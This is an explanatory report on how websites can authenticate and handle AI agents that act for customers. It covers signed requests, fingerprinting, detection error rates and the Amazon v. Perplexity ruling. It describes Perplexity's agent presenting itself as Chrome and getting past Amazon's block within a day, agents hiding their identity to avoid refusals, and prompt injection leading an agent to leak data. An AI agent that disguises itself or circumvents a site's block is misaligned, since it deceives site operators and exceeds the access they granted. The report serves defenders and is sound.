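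An impostor might instead copy a genuine signature, for example from a badly protected log of the hotel site's traffic. Suppose the agent had signed a request to view room 214, the way Willison recorded. The copy fails on any other website because the rebuilt text contains a different host name. It also fails on a request to change the payout account on the hotel site, because the method and path are different. If the agent had signed only the compulsory parts, the copy would have worked for any action on the hotel site until it expired. In either case, the signature expires after an hour and the copy then fails everywhere. Writing a later expiry time into the header doesn't help, because the expiry time is part of the signed text.

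An exact copy sent within the hour passes all of those checks, so the service can detect it only by its repeated nonce. The service must store every nonce until its signature expires and reject any repeat. If the service has several servers, they must share these records, or the same copy could succeed once on each.

An impostor gains little by repeating a page view but could do real harm by repeating a booking. If the agent signed a booking request without a digest, an impostor could attach the signature to a form with different dates or another guest's name. The impostor would also need Marta's cookie, but a carelessly kept log that includes signatures may well include cookies too. The draft lets a service refuse a request with code 403 and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce. This seems worth doing for bookings and payments. A signed digest of the form would be better still,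 if the operator is willing to supply one.

Verification can fail even when the agent is genuine. A proxy in front of the site may rewrite the host name or path, which changes the text that the site rebuilds to verify the request. OpenAI advises owners whose sites block its genuine traffic to check that their proxies preserve all three headers.

A directory may also be temporarily unreachable. Meunier and Major distinguish an invalid signature from one the service could not verify, and they recommend handling the second like any other uncertain bot traffic. Otherwise, an outage at one operator could make all of its agents look like impostors.

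The worst case is a stolen private key, since the thief can sign anything with it. The draft provides no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but each service keeps accepting it until the service's stored copy of the directory expires. With the caching period in the draft's example, that can take a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature that names chatgpt.com proves that someone holding a key published there signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The link to OpenAI comes from outside the protocol, from an OpenAI help page that names the key directory at chatgpt.com as the source of its keys. A signature is therefore good evidence of the operator when the service knows who owns the domain, but otherwise it shows only that the same party has come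 back.

Sometimes the company that signs an agent's requests only supplies the browser. Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's first group of signed agents in August 2025: ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide remote browsers for other people's agents and sign the requests those agents send. Cloudflare has a similar service. According to its *Automatic request headers*, customers can change the User-Agent string, but the signature identifies the request as Cloudflare's. A signature from such a platform shows only that the sender is one of its customers.

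The same is true of ChatGPT's agent. Web Bot Auth doesn't identify users, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could then use it to track that person. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. The hotel site could then block one abusive customer and keep serving the rest. But the identifier wouldn't show what that customer had asked the agent to do, and proving the user's permission needs a separate mechanism.

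A signature is not evidence that an operator has good intentions. An operator whose domain has a bad reputation can switch to another, and the protocol is not meant to prevent this. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

A valid agent identity doesn't show that a language model is involved, because an ordinary script can use one too, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They propose giving visitors a long passage with a question about it, which a language model should find easy and a simple script hard. Eight models answered 96.5 percent of such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for). The test could help a service keep out cheap junk submissions, but it would do little against account theft, since a thief can also pay for a language model.

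A signature also doesn't show which model an agent is running or what instructions it has. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated agents from different organisations working together and staged attacks on them. Identity checks stopped none of the attempts to secretly replace an agent's model, because the agent's key and certificate were still the right ones. A further check, which compared the model, its tools and its instructions with approved versions, stopped every attempt. But the simulation ran the agents and the checks in a single process, so the checker could inspect the model directly, whereas a website would have to rely on a report from the agent's side.

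### Why agents are harder to authenticate than people

Web Bot Auth identifies a domain, which can last for years, and doesn't try to identify individual agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain why identifying individual agents would be much harder. A person has one body, with a face and fingerprints that change slowly, so a bank can compare today's customer with the one who opened the account. But an operator can copy an agent's model and settings and run many instances at once. Each copy can present the same credential, and the service can't tell them apart unless the credential is tied to specific hardware.

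Many agents also exist only for a single task and keep no memory of it afterwards. A service may never deal with the same agent twice, so it can't build up the history that lets it trust a regular customer. Agents are less predictable than people, because the same input can produce different actions, and a change to an agent's instructions can alter what it does after it has signed in.

Organisations often make agents harder to identify by not giving them their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. If an organisation shares keys, its logs may not show which agent did what.

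Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity systems designed from first principles. That seems too strong when a website only needs to know which company operates an agent, as is usually the case. Well-established cryptography can already show that a request came from OpenAI, provided OpenAI signs it. Their argument is stronger for a service that wants to hold a particular agent accountable, because a company-wide signature doesn't distinguish between the company's agents.

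### How far the standard has got

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF set up a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The group's official page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists April 2026 as the target for sending the main specifications to the committee that approves internet standards. The group missed that date. It adopted the text by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

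The group's charter excludes work on user identity, bot reputation and the detection of bots that don't sign. Under the charter, the group should also avoid creating bottlenecks, but some critics fear that the companies that verify agents will become gatekeepers.

The format is still changing. In Willison's recording, the Signature-Agent header contained only the operator's address, and OpenAI's help page still shows it that way. The current draft requires a label in front of the address, and Google's requests have one. A service that writes its own verifier should accept both forms for now and expect to revise its code.

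### What the main operators offer

In November 2025 Radware rated six AI bots by how well a website could verify them. It put ChatGPT's agent at the top, because OpenAI signs its requests, and ClaudeBot and Grok's crawler at the bottom, because a site had only their User-Agent strings to go on. The rating for ClaudeBot no longer holds. Anthropic now publishes a list of addresses and says that a crawler coming from one of them is its own. (It documents the hosted browsers in which Claude carries out tasks separately, under the name Claude-Agent, so a site shouldn't assume that the crawlers' list covers them.)

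Radware also rated Google-Extended "strong" for its DNS and address checks, but Google confirms that the name is only a term in robots.txt and that no genuine visitor uses it. For a site expecting agents, the relevant name is Google-Agent, which didn't exist when Radware drew up its list.

| Name | Operator | Strongest proof available | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent and Cloud browser | OpenAI | Signature | Late 2026 |
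| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Published addresses | August 2026 |
| Google-Agent | Google | Signature on some requests, otherwise address or DNS | 2026 |
| Muse | Meta | Signature on a few requests | October 2026 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Published addresses | Late 2026 |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity | Published addresses | November 2025 |
| xAI-Web-Crawler | xAI (Grok) | None beyond the User-Agent string | November 2025 |

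A site can be strictest with OpenAI's browsers, because OpenAI says the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work signs every request. An unsigned request that claims to come from that browser deserves no special treatment. But a site can't tell from the signature which OpenAI product is visiting. The Cloud browser identifies itself with the same domain as ChatGPT's agent, and the companies that check signatures list both under the agent's existing entry, even though the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to tell apart.

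Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and asks sites to keep checking IP addresses, DNS names and User-Agent strings. An impostor can therefore leave out the signature. The site must then check the IP address, which will still expose the impostor if the site uses the right file of Google's IP ranges.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports DataDome's finding that Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and its crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, around 12 October 2026. Meta did not announce the change. Few of the requests carried a signature, so a site that blocked unsigned requests from Muse would turn away most of the real customers using it.

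## Handling agents that give no proof of identity

Most agents that visit a website for a customer offer no proof of who runs them. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, examined traffic on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September 2026. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7 percent of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate carried no verified identity. A service that required verification would have turned away nearly all of these sessions if it had recognized them as agents.

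### Why a real agent looks like a customer

An agent that fills in forms needs a full browser, usually Chrome or another browser built from the same code. Unless the operator changes it, the agent's User-Agent string is the same one that millions of people's browsers send. Some agents also run on the user's own computer. Claude for Chrome, for example, is a browser extension that can use the user's stored cookies. If Marta uses such an agent, the hotel site receives requests from her laptop, with her home IP address and session cookies. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) conclude in *FP-Agent* that a site can't distinguish agents of this kind from people by IP address and User-Agent string.

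Running on the user's machine also makes an agent's identity harder to prove. Anthropic can publish the IP addresses of its own servers but not those of its customers' home computers, so a website couldn't tell a local agent that gave its operator's name from an impostor. The agent could sign its requests, but a signing key installed on millions of home computers wouldn't stay secret for long. The operator would have to keep the key on a server and sign each request there.

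Agents in the cloud can also look like ordinary visitors. According to Cequence, as reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic* (Lagonsin, 2026), Meta's Muse runs in a real Chrome browser on rented machines and connects through a consumer VPN, which replaces a visitor's network address with one of its own. Cequence also saw Muse sign in at financial institutions and complete multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. A successful sign-in therefore doesn't show that a person is present.

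Muse is too common for a site to treat as an oddity. It sent 59 percent of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, and Meta signs only a few of them. (The percentage covers only agents that HUMAN Security managed to recognise.)

### The browser update that exposed a fleet

In the autumn of 2026, a browser update exposed one such agent at a large telecom carrier. Pogorelec reports that new automated traffic reached the carrier's sites the day after a big consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to accounts, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for trade-in and put new ones in the cart, always identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec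 doesn't name the agent, but the date and behaviour fit Muse.

Then a new version of the browser came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but in the suspicious traffic its share rose from almost nothing to about 98 percent in roughly 48 hours. A company that manages a fleet of cloud browsers can replace them all at once, while thousands of households update at different times.

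This clue works only on a group of visits. A single visitor with the new version might belong to the fleet or might have restarted a laptop that morning. Someone also has to separate the suspicious traffic from the rest before measuring how fast it updates, and Pogorelec doesn't explain how that was done here. An employer that updates all its office computers overnight would cause a similar but smaller jump.

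A shared update schedule also isn't evidence of intent. More than 270,000 of the fleet's transactions were scored as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. That seems right for visitors who were checking their own bills, provided the monitoring could detect if one of them started doing something else.

### What a browser gives away

A service can also look for traces of automation in a single visit, using a fingerprint like the one that linked GreyNoise's scanners. Part of the fingerprint comes from the opening message that the visitor's software sends to set up an encrypted connection, before the page loads. This message lists the encryption methods the software supports, and different programs send different lists. Once the page has loaded, its code can read the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and much else.

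Fayolle and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence helps identify a visitor. They set up honeysites, websites built only to observe their visitors, and recorded 1,383 visits in January and February 2026. The visitors were six AI agents, several older automation tools, and people using Chrome and Firefox. The researchers excluded the simplest tools, trained a classifier on four fifths of the remaining visits, and used it to predict whether each of the other visits came from a person or a particular tool.

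| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser characteristics | 93.1% |
| Everything combined | 99.3% |

Agents in the cloud were the easiest to recognise, because an operator tends to run them on identical machines. ChatGPT's agent reported 13 processor cores and the same screen size every time, and its opening message alone was enough to identify it. Agents on a person's own computer were harder to recognise, because they shared much of their fingerprint with the person's browser. Some agents had settings meant to disguise them, but these settings often made them easier to detect by producing combinations of values that real browsers rarely have.

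The 99.3 percent figure is a poor predictor of results on a public website. The human visits all came from two Linux laptops, while real customers use phones, old tablets and work computers with unusual settings. The training and test data also both contained visits from the same machines. The experiment shows that current agents leave traces, but it can't show how often a public site would mistake a human visitor for an agent. ChatGPT's agent had the clearest fingerprint, but it already signs its requests, so a site can identify it without fingerprinting.

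### Typing, scrolling and mouse movements

Wang and colleagues found browser characteristics much less useful. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on their own website, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They had 56 students do the same tasks. On one Mac, three of the agents had exactly the same browser fingerprint because they all used that Mac's ordinary browser environment. A classifier that relied on browser characteristics had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

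Using behaviour instead raised the score to 0.999. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than the agents. Their mouse pointers travelled across the page, while the agents' pointers appeared only where the agents clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. These differences distinguished the agents from people and mostly distinguished the agents from one another.

The near-perfect score depended on the classifier having trained on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, and was lowest for flight booking. Adding browser characteristics raised it to at least 0.93, but the training and test data came from the same students and machines, so part of that gain may come from recognising familiar computers. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to perform best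 with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. An agent could open the payout page and submit a new account number before then.

Fifty-six students are also a narrow sample of the people who book hotels. Someone who navigates by keyboard or dictates text produces no mouse movements, and a password manager fills in a form much as an agent does. A hotel site that treated these signs as proof of automation could lock out customers with disabilities.

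Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with two of Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. The classifier recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's controls fully blocked only one, Manus. The comparison favoured the classifier, because the researchers had trained it on those same seven agents and the free controls mainly target bots that identify themselves. Manus probably identified itself, since it is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Still, a site owner who turns on a switch called "Block AI Bots" might reasonably expect it to stop undeclared agents, which it didn't do in this test.

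Control of a session can also pass from a person to an agent partway through. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* gives the example of a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. A site that labelled the session "human" at the start would be wrong by the time of payment, so Cloudflare recommends assessing behaviour continuously.

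### Tracing a copied page to the visitor who took it

A service can sometimes identify an undeclared visitor that copies its content by checking where that content later appears. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each visitor saw slightly different facts, such as a different home town, and saw the same ones on later visits. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a home town that only one visitor had seen, its answer must have drawn on that visit. To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers ignored any visitor linked to a chatbot by only one detail.

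Of the 18 chatbots with results, six repeated facts shown to visitors with generic browser names, and ten, by the researchers' count, repeated facts shown to search engines' crawlers. Blocking a chatbot's own crawler may therefore achieve little if the chatbot gets the page through a search engine. When a chatbot repeats a fact shown to a particular visitor, that also doesn't identify who sent the visitor, since the chatbot's owner may have bought the content from another company.

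Restricting access later had little effect. The researchers took ten sites offline and added a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots to each of the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Because all the sites had already been open for two months, the experiment doesn't show what robots.txt would have achieved from the first day.

The hotel site could use only part of the method. It can't show invented prices or addresses to people who may be real customers, and if it made harmless changes to the wording instead, a chatbot might lose them when paraphrasing. The method also gives no information about a visitor who signs in and changes an account.

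### The price of an honest name

Many websites refuse agents that identify themselves, which gives agents a reason not to. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured this in October 2026 with a system called PARALLAX. The system requested the same pages within a minute or two under different names, including Chrome's and those of well-known AI bots, and changed nothing else in the request. It also requested each page several times as Chrome to measure how much the page changed by itself.

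The study started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and obtained valid results for 4,705 separate sites, all of which served the page to Chrome. When a request used the name ChatGPT-User, 21 percent of the sites refused it on at least one page, 5 percent sent altered content and 74 percent sent the same page. Only 0.5 percent refused a request using Firefox's name, and 5.7 percent refused a bot with an unfamiliar name.

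These results supply the comparison missing from DataDome's test, in which 79.7 percent of sites let in a bot falsely calling itself ChatGPT-User. PARALLAX found almost the same admission rate, but using the name made a bot less likely to be allowed to read a page. Chen and colleagues didn't sign in or visit shopping carts, so the name may still help an impostor there.

Sites, or the companies that filter their traffic, often seem to have refused requests because they came without proof of identity. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that sites had refused to serve them when they used the name Claude-User, and had Anthropic's real fetcher request the same pages from one of its published addresses. It received 77 percent of them. The fetcher declined to retrieve another 14 percent, and the sites blocked only 2 percent. The real fetcher also used different software, which may have made some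 difference, and a test of 180 pages and one company is limited evidence about verified agents in general.

An operator that cares only about completing its users' tasks therefore has an incentive to stop declaring an agent's identity when the agent can't prove it. On 1,028 sites, Chen and colleagues used a full browser and changed only its name to ChatGPT-User, and 19.3 percent of the sites then refused it. They also tested a simpler program under AI bots' names, and renaming it Chrome eliminated between 61 and 69 percent of the refusals, depending on the connection.

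The ChatGPT-User in Chen and colleagues' study was itself an impostor, so the sites were entitled to refuse it, though the study describes the result as a penalty for honesty. A new company's agent that used its own name would probably be treated more like the unfamiliar bot, which 5.7 percent of sites refused. The higher refusal rate applies best to a well-known company's agent running on a user's own computer, because sites would recognize its name but have no published address to check it against.

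Some site owners may not know that they are refusing agents. Sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid AI page fetchers accounted for 88 percent of the refusals those fetchers received. Cloudflare and Akamai, which offers similar services, handled 49 percent of the sites but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals of AI bots. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32 percent refused even the unfamiliar bot, compared with 0.9 percent of those behind Cloudflare. An owner who wants agents' business should check the filtering company's settings as well as robots.txt.

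When an agent only wants to read a page and gives a name without proof, a site can treat it like a visitor that gave no name. The agent gets no exemption from any check, but it isn't penalized for giving a name, so it has less reason to hide its identity. Wider use of Web Bot Auth would help more, because small operators could then prove their identity too.

### When half the alarms are false

When visitors don't disclose whether they are people or agents, a site has to rely on a detector's guess. Suppose the hotel site receives a million visits, 1 percent of them from agents. Its detector catches 95 percent of agent visits and wrongly flags 1 percent of human visits. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 agent visits and 9,900 of the 990,000 human visits. More than half of the 19,400 flagged visits come from people, even though the detector classifies 99 percent of human visits correctly.

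The result depends heavily on how common agents are. The same detector would do much better where they made up a tenth of the visits, and far worse where they were rare:

| Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |

For much of the web, 1 percent may be too high. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites HUMAN Security's finding that agents that use a browser made up 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in 2025, which is itself only part of all traffic. But the number of these agents has grown since then. In Arkose's data, sessions from Muse alone rose more than thirtyfold in September 2026.

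A better detector would help, but the published tests are too small to show that one exists. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes, but its test included only about 109 sessions by people, all students. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of people would have about a one in three chance of making no errors on 109 independent sessions. The evidence is weaker still because each student contributed several sessions, so the sessions weren't independent.

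A correct flag isn't a reason to refuse the visitor either. Arkose classed 77.4 percent of agent sessions as legitimate. If that share held on the hotel site, about 7,350 of the 9,500 agents flagged would be working for real customers. Blocking everything the detector flagged would turn away roughly 17,250 customers or their agents to stop about 2,150 other visitors. These numbers are only an illustration, because Arkose's share comes from different sites and depends on its own judgement of what is legitimate. But blocking would still turn away many customers even if the true share were a good deal lower.

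Arkose found that 96.8 percent of sessions from an agent called Instinct looked medium or high risk, because the agent used techniques that attackers also use. Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack.

### Which requests to allow, slow down, challenge or refuse

The hotel site can avoid most of this damage by basing its strictness on the requested action. A detector's guess is good enough to justify slowing a visitor down, since a person slowed by mistake loses a few seconds. It is too weak to justify refusing a customer or approving a change of bank account.

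| Request | Usual response | When to be stricter |
|---|---|---|
| View a room | Allow | Slow down a visitor who works through the whole catalogue |
| Sign in | Allow | Slow down after repeated failures, and refuse a visitor who does nothing but fail |
| Book a room | Allow | Ask the account holder to confirm an unusual price or several bookings in a row |
| Change the payout account | Challenge everyone | Refuse without the account holder's confirmation |
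| Delete the account | Challenge everyone | Refuse without the account holder's confirmation |

HUMAN Security's October figures and Cequence's both show that agents mostly view rooms. Refusing these requests would lose the site bookings and protect little, because anyone can see the same pages in a browser. The site should instead limit the volume of requests from any visitor.

For dangerous requests, a puzzle that tests whether the visitor is human is the wrong challenge, because Marta may have sent an agent. Such tests are also unreliable. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, one of Cloudflare's automatic checks stopped ChatGPT's agent but let several others through. A site that relied on that check would have lost a booking from a real customer using ChatGPT's agent and still admitted other agents. Checks also burden people. Cloudflare counted 5.35 billion security checks a day in 2025,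 up from 2.14 billion in 2023.

A confirmation sent to Marta's phone works no matter who makes the request. It should show the new bank account, and she should approve it on the phone. Sending only a code is weaker, because she might give it to her agent without knowing what it is for, and agents already complete sign-ins that require such codes.

A site can reasonably refuse a request outright in a few clear cases. A visitor without valid proof of identity may ask for a privilege reserved for verified agents, such as exemption from the sign-in limits. The site can refuse the privilege and still let the visitor use the ordinary sign-in page. A visitor may also request something no legitimate customer would, such as the server's settings file.

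At least one travel company, a customer of Cequence, already works roughly this way. Cequence says the company began blocking nearly one in five of Muse's requests, those it judged abnormal, and let the rest through. Cequence sells the tool for doing this and hasn't said how many blocked requests were for people's legitimate errands. A site that adopts the same approach should count the legitimate requests it blocks, for example by checking how many blocked visitors later complete the same booking another way.

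## Whether a website can require agents to identify themselves

A website that can't reliably detect undeclared agents could instead require them to identify themselves. Amazon does this in its Conditions of Use, and it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, for letting an undeclared agent shop in Amazon's store. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how the country's main anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. Amazon lost, but the court's reason for ruling against it leaves most of the argument about identification unresolved.

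### From a blocked browser to an injunction

The agent is the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025), the dispute began in November 2024, before Comet existed. Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult. Perplexity stopped and agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

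In August 2025, Amazon noticed that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was identifying itself as Google Chrome while using Amazon's store. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. According to Amazon, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got past the block.

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law. The CFAA prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation, and victims can sue over losses of at least $5,000. Amazon's customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. Amazon relied on the 2016 case Facebook v. Power Ventures, summarised in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and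 other western states, held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with it.

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the agent out of customers' accounts during the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

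### Who "accesses" Amazon?

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction, deciding that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. They did not decide whether an agent may pose as Chrome or whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers directly, because its servers never contact Amazon's. When a customer asks for a product, Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the customer's computer then sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

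The judges also concluded that Perplexity does not enter them through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the person using it is the customer.

The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were violating the CFAA, customers who used the Assistant might be committing a crime by helping, and they thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that. They distinguished the Power Ventures case because the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and because the judges in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and assumed that access had occurred.

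Amazon's lawyer replied at the hearing that the customer can't be the only one shopping, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, from the technical blog Educated Guesswork, quotes this reply and answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the customer's computer, and Amazon would presumably object just as much. The blog also points out that a company could send its own commands through a customer's browser without the customer having asked for anything. The traffic would still come from the customer's computer. The judges' test is fairly easy to apply, but it depends on the path of the requests, which doesn't always show who is in control.

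The ruling therefore helps services least against agents that run on people's own computers, which are also the hardest to recognise. Cloud agents, such as ChatGPT's agent and Meta's Muse, contact websites from machines that the operator owns or rents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that these agents carry greater legal risk.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but a customer who chose to use the Assistant would probably blame it for that (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026).

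On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it weakened website owners' power to set terms for agents entering their secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The judges had assessed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and they sent the case back to the trial court.

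### What a service can still do

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. Their holding covers access under the two anti-hacking laws, and only as applied to Comet's Assistant on Amazon. Several other routes remain:

| Route | Position after the ruling | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law, against the maker of an agent in the user's browser | Unlikely to succeed in the Ninth Circuit if the agent works like Comet's | The user counts as the visitor |
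| Anti-hacking law, against an operator whose own machines contact the site | Open | Very little case law on AI agents |
| Terms of service, against users | Expressly preserved | The service must act against its own customers |
| Contract or other civil claims, against the operator | Open | The service must prove a separate legal wrong by the operator |
| Technical barriers | Available without going to court | Agents may get around them |

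Contract claims can succeed where the CFAA fails. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit found that copying public pages was not access without authorisation. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. Perplexity's position may be different, because the clearest breach of Amazon's terms is by the customers who agreed to them. Amazon could accuse Perplexity of inducing that breach, which is a form of tortious interference. Wilson Sonsini also mentions trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property, and the copyright law against circumventing technical protections.

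The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through terms of service for its users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), warns that if sites turn their wishes into contracts and enforce them against visitors, people could face legal claims for everyday browsing unless they read every site's terms. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a wish that Amazon had stated so clearly. In practice, a service would probably close a customer's account before suing, and it would have to detect the agent first.

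### Why services want to know

News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, argued in a brief supporting Amazon that "effective authorization depends on accurate identification". A site that admits people but not software has not agreed to admit software that poses as a person. The publishers accepted that reading Amazon's public pages without signing in would not by itself violate the CFAA, but they objected to agents using pages behind a password or paywall.

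Publishers' income depends on distinguishing people from agents. Advertisers pay to reach people, and a publisher that can't tell the two apart can't show how many people it reached. Links that earn a commission when a reader buys something only work if a person follows them. Registration pages, which turn casual readers into subscribers, produce misleading figures if agents fill them in. To correct its figures, though, a publisher needs to know only that a visitor is software, not whose software it is.

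Amazon's security argument also requires agents to identify the company that operates them. Kaba cites reports that attackers could use prompt injection to make Comet's agent steal data, and that the agent would ask its user for bank details on an obvious phishing site. Suppose the hotel-booking site learnt that one company's agent was unusually easy to mislead. The site could stop that agent from changing payout accounts until its operator fixed the fault, without restricting other agents. If agents didn't identify themselves, the site would have to restrict all of them or none, and it wouldn't know which company to contact.

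Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit. Browsers often have serious security flaws, and the blog asks whether Amazon worries about browser makers who are slow to fix them. But such flaws are valuable, and an attacker is unlikely to use one just to steal an iPad. The blog concedes that prompt injection could become a real threat to Amazon's customers if it were easy and cheap. Identification would help a site respond to prompt injection but not prevent it, because an agent that identifies itself correctly can still obey hidden text in a room description.

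Amazon also wanted to decide whether shopping agents could use its store. It said publicly that shopping apps should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. If the Assistant had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it, so Perplexity had little reason to comply. Many other sites also refuse agents that give an AI company's name.

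Perplexity told the court that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes this. But many Amazon searches return products that sellers have paid to promote, and an agent can ignore these promotions. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to refuse agents as well as a security reason to identify them. A rule that agents must identify themselves would be easier to defend if the site also promised not to refuse an agent just because it identified itself.

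### The agent as the user's tool

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations. They argued that a customer who shops with Comet is still the one visiting Amazon, just as a customer using Firefox is. The judges largely adopted this view and, as EFF noted afterwards, praised the brief's description of how Comet works.

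EFF's greater concern was that a site able to invoke the CFAA against any program it disliked could also threaten the makers of password managers and of screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Facebook made a similar threat in 2020 against a small company whose browser changed how Facebook looked. Educated Guesswork adds that a site could forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of any browser that blocked ads without declaring it.

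Some sites give unfamiliar browsers a worse page, so small browser makers often use Chrome's User-Agent string. Vivaldi mostly does this, and Brave does something similar. Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. Avoiding worse pages is an innocent reason for Comet to call itself Chrome while a person is using it, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity refused to indicate when the Assistant had taken over, or why it released a new version a day after Amazon's block.

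The comparison with a screen reader also has limits. A screen reader presents a page to a person, who decides what to do, whereas Comet's Assistant clicks and types on instructions from a model on Perplexity's servers, and text on the page can mislead that model. Calling the Assistant a tool answers the CFAA question, but the owner of the hotel site still has to consider how the tool might go wrong.

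The two sides also describe the risk to passwords differently. Kaba complains that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect them, while EFF cites evidence in the case that passwords stay on the customer's device. Both can be true, since a company may reserve a right that its software doesn't use. A website can't check whether the software collects passwords, so it has to take the operator's word.

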